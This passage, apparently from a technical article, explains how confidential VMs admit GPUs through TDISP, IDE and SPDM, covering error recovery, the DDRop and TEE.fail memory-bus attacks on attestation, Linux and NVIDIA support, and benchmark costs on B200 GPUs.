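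The CVM usually notices a problem when it reads a GPU register and gets a value with every bit set to 1. It can then ask for the TDI's state through the TSM. Intel advises device makers to design registers so that this value can only mean an error. The GPU does not send the CVM an alarm. The host could block or delay one, and the CVM might already have used bad data by the time it arrived.

The weights and prompts are still in the GPU's memory at this point. The DSM may erase them immediately or wait for a stop request, but it must not expose them in the meantime. The TDI cannot return to CONFIG_UNLOCKED until they are gone. The CVM still has its own copy of the weights in private memory, but any unfinished answers are lost. If the customer wants to continue, the host must lock the TDI again, and the CVM must repeat its checks and reload the weights.

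Two mistakes during recovery could still cause harm. First, the CVM might rely on the host's claim that the GPU has been detached, and reuse the memory it had opened to the GPU for DMA. If the claim is false, the GPU may still have access to that memory, so Intel says the CVM should confirm the detachment with the TSM. Second, the GPU might reuse the number of an unanswered read request. Intel warned device makers about this in its 2023 guide, two years before CERT/CC published Completion Timeout Redirection, a similar flaw in IDE.

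### What the CVM and its owner still have to trust

In the example, the DSM detects the changed register, stops the DMA and erases the weights, but nobody outside the GPU can confirm that it has done so. Intel's TSM does not track the TDI's current state, because there is no guarantee of how the DSM handles the transitions. The CVM therefore depends on the device maker's firmware and the hardware beneath it. A bug in the code that separates the slices of a GPU could expose one customer's weights to another, and the certificate, measurements and interface report would all look normal.

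The reference values also come from the device maker. If the maker approves a flawed version or is slow to withdraw one, it misleads every customer who uses those values. On the processor side, the CVM relies on the TSM to enforce the mappings and compare the hashes correctly, and on the processor to isolate the CVM and the TSM from the host.

A remote customer can check some of this evidence directly. The processor signs a statement of which code the CVM started with and which TSM firmware is running. The GPU signs its measurements, and Intel's TSM passes on the full signed record of that exchange, so a remote verifier does not have to trust the host's account of it. The signature also reduces the amount of GPU firmware the customer has to trust, because the customer relies on the GPU's root of trust, the small component that holds the signing key. If only the SPDM session protected the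 measurements, any firmware component that managed the session could forge them. AMD lets a CVM delegate checking the GPU's certificates entirely to a remote party.

The SPDM session and the TSM's hash protect the interface report, but a remote customer can check neither, because both are visible only from inside the server. The customer also cannot see whether the TDI is in RUN, which mappings the CVM accepted, or whether the GPU that signed the measurements is the one attached to this CVM. The signed record proves only that a genuine GPU with approved firmware exists somewhere. For everything else, the customer relies on the CVM's software to refuse an unsuitable device. Only the processor's attestation tells the customer which software the CVM is running, so if that attestation is false, the GPU's evidence is of little use.

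### DDRop

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) produced such false evidence on Intel TDX. They built a small circuit board that sits between a server's processor and a memory module and drops selected writes, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. The parts cost $159 per system in a batch of ten. An attacker needs brief physical access once to install the board, and can then run the rest of the attack from software if they control the hypervisor.

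The memory encryption in TDX and SEV-SNP keeps data secret but does not guarantee that it is current, and stale data still decrypts correctly. IDE would catch an attempt to substitute stale data on the PCIe link, because its counters reveal a missing or repeated packet.

In one demonstration, the researchers started their own CVM and replaced the record of its initial code with that of a legitimate workload. TDX then issued a valid attestation report containing the false record. In another, they switched a victim's CVM into debug mode, read its memory in plaintext and restored the original setting, so its attestation looked unchanged. TDX's optional, stronger memory integrity protection prevents the second attack but not the first. The board can also interfere with CVMs on AMD's platform, although the researchers report forged attestation only for TDX.

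The forged report undermines the protection that SPDM, IDE and TDISP give a remote customer, even though neither demonstration attacks those standards. An attacker could attach a genuine GPU to the false CVM. The GPU would present a valid certificate and correct measurements, IDE would encrypt its traffic, and the DSM would enforce every TDISP rule. The customer would see the expected evidence and release the key to the model's weights, and the attacker's software would receive the key.

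TEE.fail, a forerunner of DDRop, was published in October 2025. It recorded the traffic between processor and memory and recovered secret keys that Intel servers use for attestation. DDRop works with the memory bus at full speed. Earlier boards for this type of memory could only observe traffic, according to De Meulemeester and colleagues, and they needed bulky equipment and a slowed-down bus, which made them easier to notice.

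Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail by saying that such physical attacks are outside the scope of their products' protections. That position is consistent for a chip maker, since memory encryption that also guaranteed freshness would need extra storage and memory traffic. But it leaves customers exposed to the operator's technicians, who have access to the server racks. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that the board could also be installed by tampering during delivery or through access compelled by law enforcement. Customers who want protection from these attacks have to rely on the cloud provider's physical security.

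## Support in processors, GPUs and Linux, and the cost to AI workloads

A manufacturer's claim that a product supports TDISP may mean that the chip contains the necessary circuits, that firmware and drivers exist to use them, or that a customer can rent a machine with everything switched on. A customer who wants to run a model now needs the third, which requires every part of the server to be ready. Nertney and Mandakolathur list the requirements as a compatible processor, a Blackwell GPU, and supported firmware and driver releases. Any PCIe switch between the processor and the GPU must also let IDE traffic through.

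### Processors

Intel, AMD and Arm have each designed an architecture for TEE-I/O, and they put the TSM in different places. In the message accompanying the Linux kernel's first TEE-I/O code, the developers describe AMD's TSM as coprocessor firmware, and Intel's and Arm's as "quasi-hypervisor software" that runs on the main processor in a protected mode.

| Architecture | What serves as the TSM | Sign of IDE in silicon | Linux code |
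|---|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX Connect | The TDX module | Intel lists Xeon 6 P-core chips as affected by the IDE flaws | Link encryption posted in March 2026 |
| AMD SEV-TIO | Firmware on the security processor | AMD lists EPYC 9005 as possibly affected | Link encryption merged in 6.19 |
| Arm CCA | The Realm Management Monitor | Varies by chip maker | In development |

The evidence of hardware support is indirect. The security notices report IDE flaws in these Intel and AMD processors, which implies that the processors contain IDE. The notices do not show that the rest of TEE-I/O works on those chips, in particular a device's access to private memory. Arm licenses its designs to other companies, so a published CCA specification does not mean that any particular server chip implements CCA.

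### What Linux can do

Both the host and the CVM often run Linux, and each needs new code. Developers post patches on public mailing lists, and maintainers may take months to merge them into the official kernel. Developers are adding TDISP support in stages. The first lets the host encrypt the link, the second lets the CVM lock and accept a device, and the third adds private DMA and MMIO. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, an annual developers' meeting, list attestation as the fourth and last stage.

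Linux 6.19 completed the first stage for AMD. It came out on 8 February 2026 with support for PCIe link encryption, according to Kernel Newbies' *Linux 6.19 was released on Sunday, 8 February 2026* (2026). With this code alone, the GPU still can't reach private memory. The developers had planned this limit in advance, and in a status update on LWN, a Linux news site, they set the goal for 6.19 as link encryption "without confidential device-assignment".

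The kernel also contains some groundwork for device assignment. The change log of the central file, the Linux kernel's *kernel/linux.git/drivers/pci/tsm.c, branch v7.2-rc5* (2025), lists two additions from November 2025. One lets the host bind a TDI to a CVM, which corresponds to the locked state in TDISP. The other passes the CVM's requests to the TSM, such as a request for the interface report or a request to start.

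The operations that a CVM would use to accept a device were only placeholders when the file was first added. Later changes did not implement them, and the file had not changed again by the fifth test version of Linux 7.2, in summer 2026.

Intel's code was further behind. The patch series *[PATCH v2 00/31] PCI/TSM*, from March 2026, contains 31 patches for TDX Connect, all for link encryption, which Intel needs before it can add device assignment. Developers also posted patches for AMD device assignment in 2026.

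Linux 7.2 can update the TDX module without a reboot (Linux kernel, *kernel/linux.git/drivers/virt, branch v7.2-rc7*, 2026). Because the TDX module is also Intel's TSM, an operator can now fix a flaw in it without shutting down customers' CVMs. But the kernel developers leave the host's software to choose which version to load, whether newer or older. A customer who verified the TSM's version last month therefore needs fresh attestation to confirm which version is running now.

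A cloud provider can offer customers features that the official Linux kernel lacks by running its own patched version, as long as the CVM has matching code.

### NVIDIA's GPUs

Hopper, the first NVIDIA generation with confidential computing, uses bounce buffers. A customer who needs several Hopper GPUs can use Protected PCIe mode, which assigns all eight GPUs in a server to one CVM. The traffic between the processor and the GPUs is encrypted, but the traffic between GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast interconnect, is not. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* gives performance as the reason. Someone who tapped NVLink inside the server could read the intermediate results the GPUs exchange. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink traffic.

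NVIDIA describes Blackwell as capable of TEE-I/O, which may well be true of the silicon, but its August 2025 white paper is less clear about availability. When describing operating modes in that paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur present TDISP and IDE as an alternative to bounce buffers, given compatible parts. They later write that systems with B100 or B200 GPUs can use inline encryption "in the future".

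*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reports that the release notes for NVIDIA's driver 590 list only transfers through bounce buffers for both Hopper and Blackwell. A June 2026 benchmark with the newer driver 595.71.05 still used bounce buffers on B200 GPUs. According to the benchmark report, TDISP support was not yet shipping for that combination of hardware and software.

In Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, the processor and GPU communicate over NVLink-C2C, a direct link between chips, rather than over PCIe. PCI-SIG wrote IDE and TDISP for PCIe packets and configuration registers, so encryption on NVLink-C2C would not by itself show that Vera Rubin follows either standard. SPDM could still identify the GPU because it does not depend on PCIe. To assess the other protections, a customer would need to know what NVIDIA uses in place of TDISP's T bit, interface report and locked state,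 and whether outsiders can examine that design as they can examine TDISP.

Researchers have also designed confidential computing for other accelerators, including IPUs and NPUs, which are chips built for neural networks. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* notes that these researchers had more freedom to change the hardware than those working with commercial GPUs. These are research designs, so customers may not be able to buy such a chip and admit it to a CVM through TDISP.

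### What outsiders could establish about NVIDIA's design

NVIDIA publishes overviews of its confidential mode but not full specifications, and much of the firmware and driver code is closed. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a paper by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, reconstructs the design from patents, talks and experiments. The researchers modified the open parts of NVIDIA's driver to record its messages, and replaced an encryption library to see when the closed parts called it. They tested one H100, a Hopper GPU, in a server with AMD processors.

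Some of the protections worked as described. The researchers acted as a hostile host and read the GPU's entire 16-megabyte register area, four bytes at a time. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. Another 1,042 locations still returned values, and without documentation the researchers could not tell what they meant or whether they were sensitive.

The weaknesses they found mostly involved metadata. The driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves the queue's bookkeeping readable in shared memory. The host can see when commands run, and by changing the bookkeeping it might cause the GPU to repeat, skip or reorder them. How long large transfers take also reveals something about their size. When the GPU erases memory, it signals completion with an unprotected value that the host could alter. The researchers did not extract weights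 or prompts, and they reported their findings to NVIDIA.

The researchers could not assess the path that matters most to a customer, which carries model weights and GPU programs. It runs through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, whose relevant parts are closed. They saw CUDA fetch encryption keys and could say what it should protect, but they could not tell whether it does, so they marked the path's secrecy and integrity as unknown.

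Their findings also suggest a security reason to prefer TDISP. With bounce buffers, NVIDIA's programmers have to decide what to encrypt in each kind of message before it enters shared memory, and they can miss something. IDE encrypts the data in every packet on the stream, and with TDISP the driver could keep its queues in private memory, though NVIDIA would still have to move them there.

### Measuring the cost on a B200

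The June 2026 benchmark, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), comes from Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company. It compared protected and unprotected runs on a server with Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200 GPUs. Each pair of runs used the same GPUs, disks and model files. The protected run used the GPU's confidential mode inside a TDX CVM, so the results include the overhead of protecting both the processor and the GPU.

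| Workload | GPUs | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 | 34 to 39% less output |
| Nemotron 120B, standard software | 1 | 1.7 to 2.8% less output |
| Qwen2.5-72B, patched software, 1 to 32 requests at once | 1 | Under 1% less output |
| MiniMax-M2.7, patched software | 4 | 1.5% less output |
| MiniMax-M2.7, patched software | 8 | 2.8 to 3.6% less output |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 8 | 13% more time |
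| Training a 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 8 | 11% more time |
| Training the 41-billion-parameter model, 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% more time |

The company benefits from low figures, but it also published the high ones and the settings that produced them. The measurements are easily skewed. An early run showed a 16% loss on a workload whose real loss was 2%, because previous programs had left the GPU in a bad state. The authors then began rebooting between runs.

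### 185 submissions per step

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor sends the GPU a series of small programs to run. Sending each program took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 microseconds with it.

vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, makes about 185 such submissions per step. The expected delay is therefore

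185 × 12 µs = 2,220 µs ≈ 2.2 ms per step.

Asad and Grunseid tested this prediction on a real model, Qwen3.5-9B, serving eight requests at once. It produced 1,772 tokens a second without protection and 1,179 with it. Each step yields one token per request, so a step took 8 ÷ 1,772 = 4.51 ms without protection and 8 ÷ 1,179 = 6.79 ms with it. The difference of 2.28 ms is very close to the prediction. It made each step 50% longer and reduced output by a third.

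This calculation is less accurate in other cases. In an artificial test with 181 submissions per step, protection added 3.7 ms, or about 20 microseconds per submission. With all eight GPUs in confidential mode, a submission took about 31 microseconds. Asad and Grunseid advise treating 12 microseconds as a minimum.

They attribute the delay to the encrypted command channel between the driver and the GPU's control processor. That explanation is uncertain, because *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found that CUDA on the H100 starts GPU programs largely without the part of the driver that uses this channel. The measured delay is the same whatever its cause, but the cause affects how likely it is that the delay can be removed.

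Software can avoid most of the delay by making fewer submissions. CUDA graphs record a series of GPU programs and submit them all at once. In the artificial test, recording the whole step as one graph cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%. vLLM already uses graphs, but it splits each step at every attention layer, so 185 submissions remain.

### Why the loss on one GPU ranges from 39% to almost nothing

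SGLang, another serving program, normally copies each new token back to the processor while the GPU begins the next step. In confidential mode, the copy goes through a bounce buffer and the program has to wait for it, which leaves the GPU idle. With 64 requests running at once, the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%. Nemotron lost little performance because its design prevents this overlap even without confidential mode.

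The main patch moves the copying to a separate worker so that the GPU can keep working. With the patch, Qwen2.5-72B ran at almost its unprotected speed, although it still lost 6.5% in one test with long prompts. This result is not directly comparable with the 39% loss, which was measured on Qwen3-8B, a model about a ninth of the size, whose short steps make any fixed delay a larger share of the total time. Another single-GPU test gives a better comparison: the patch cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 ms, about the same as without protection. The standard releases of the serving programs did not yet include the patch in mid-2026, so a customer who installed one could expect the larger loss.

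### Several GPUs

A large model has to be spread over several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink. Encryption reduced the speed of direct copies between GPUs by 11 to 18%. The speed of an all-reduce, in which the GPUs add up their partial results, fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes a second. This is a 16% loss, though Asad and Grunseid give it as 10%. The median delay for a small write to another GPU rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

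The performance loss depends on the requests. The figure of about 3% for eight GPUs is for 32 simultaneous requests with 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers. With 256-token answers, the loss was 14.4%. The GPUs exchange much more data while processing the prompt than while generating each token, so a longer answer spreads the initial overhead over more output. A service that classifies long documents with one-word answers would probably have a loss above 3%.

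Small differences between these results mean little, because single runs of the 2,048-token case gave losses of 4.8% and 1.1%. The main figures are medians of five runs. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss and kept 94% of the output, because MiniMax-M2.7 gained little from the extra GPUs.

Training slows down more because the GPUs exchange results throughout. Asad and Grunseid summarize the slowdown as 10 to 13%, which leaves out the 8-bit run that took 24% longer. Even without protection, the 8-bit run was slower than the 16-bit run on this server, at 14.5 seconds per step against 13.95, so it may not have been well tuned. Asad and Grunseid recommend 16-bit numbers for confidential training.

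### Which costs TDISP would remove

TDISP should help most with bulk transfers between the processor and the GPU. Today's software encryption uses about one processor core per GPU and reaches around 10 gigabytes a second at best. In another test, transfers ran at 3.5 gigabytes a second with protection and 51.6 without it. At these protected rates, loading 100 gigabytes of weights takes between 10 and 29 seconds instead of 2. IDE should remove this bottleneck. The difference would be hardly noticeable on a server that loads its model once a day, but it would matter on one that often swaps models or moves data out of GPU memory.

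The gain could be larger in clusters. Network cards can normally write directly into GPU memory, a technique called GPUDirect RDMA, but NVIDIA blocks it in confidential mode. Data from another server has to pass through the processor and the bounce buffer instead. Some operators use separate servers to process prompts and generate answers, which requires fast transfers between them. If both the GPU and the network card supported TDISP, they could again transfer data directly, inside the protected area. Asad and Grunseid did not measure such a cluster, and they describe the benefit of TDISP as a prospect rather than a result.

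IDE might remove the delay on each submission by making separate encryption of the commands unnecessary, but NVIDIA would have to change its driver and firmware to take advantage of that. A single GPU with patched software has little overhead left to remove. The standards also add extra bytes on the link and setup time before the CVM can start work.

NVLink encryption would stay, because traffic between GPUs does not cross PCIe and so neither IDE nor TDISP applies to it. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown in training to this traffic, along with most of the slowdown that remains when a patched model runs on eight GPUs. If they are right, a company training on eight Blackwell GPUs would still lose about a tenth of its speed with TDISP switched on.
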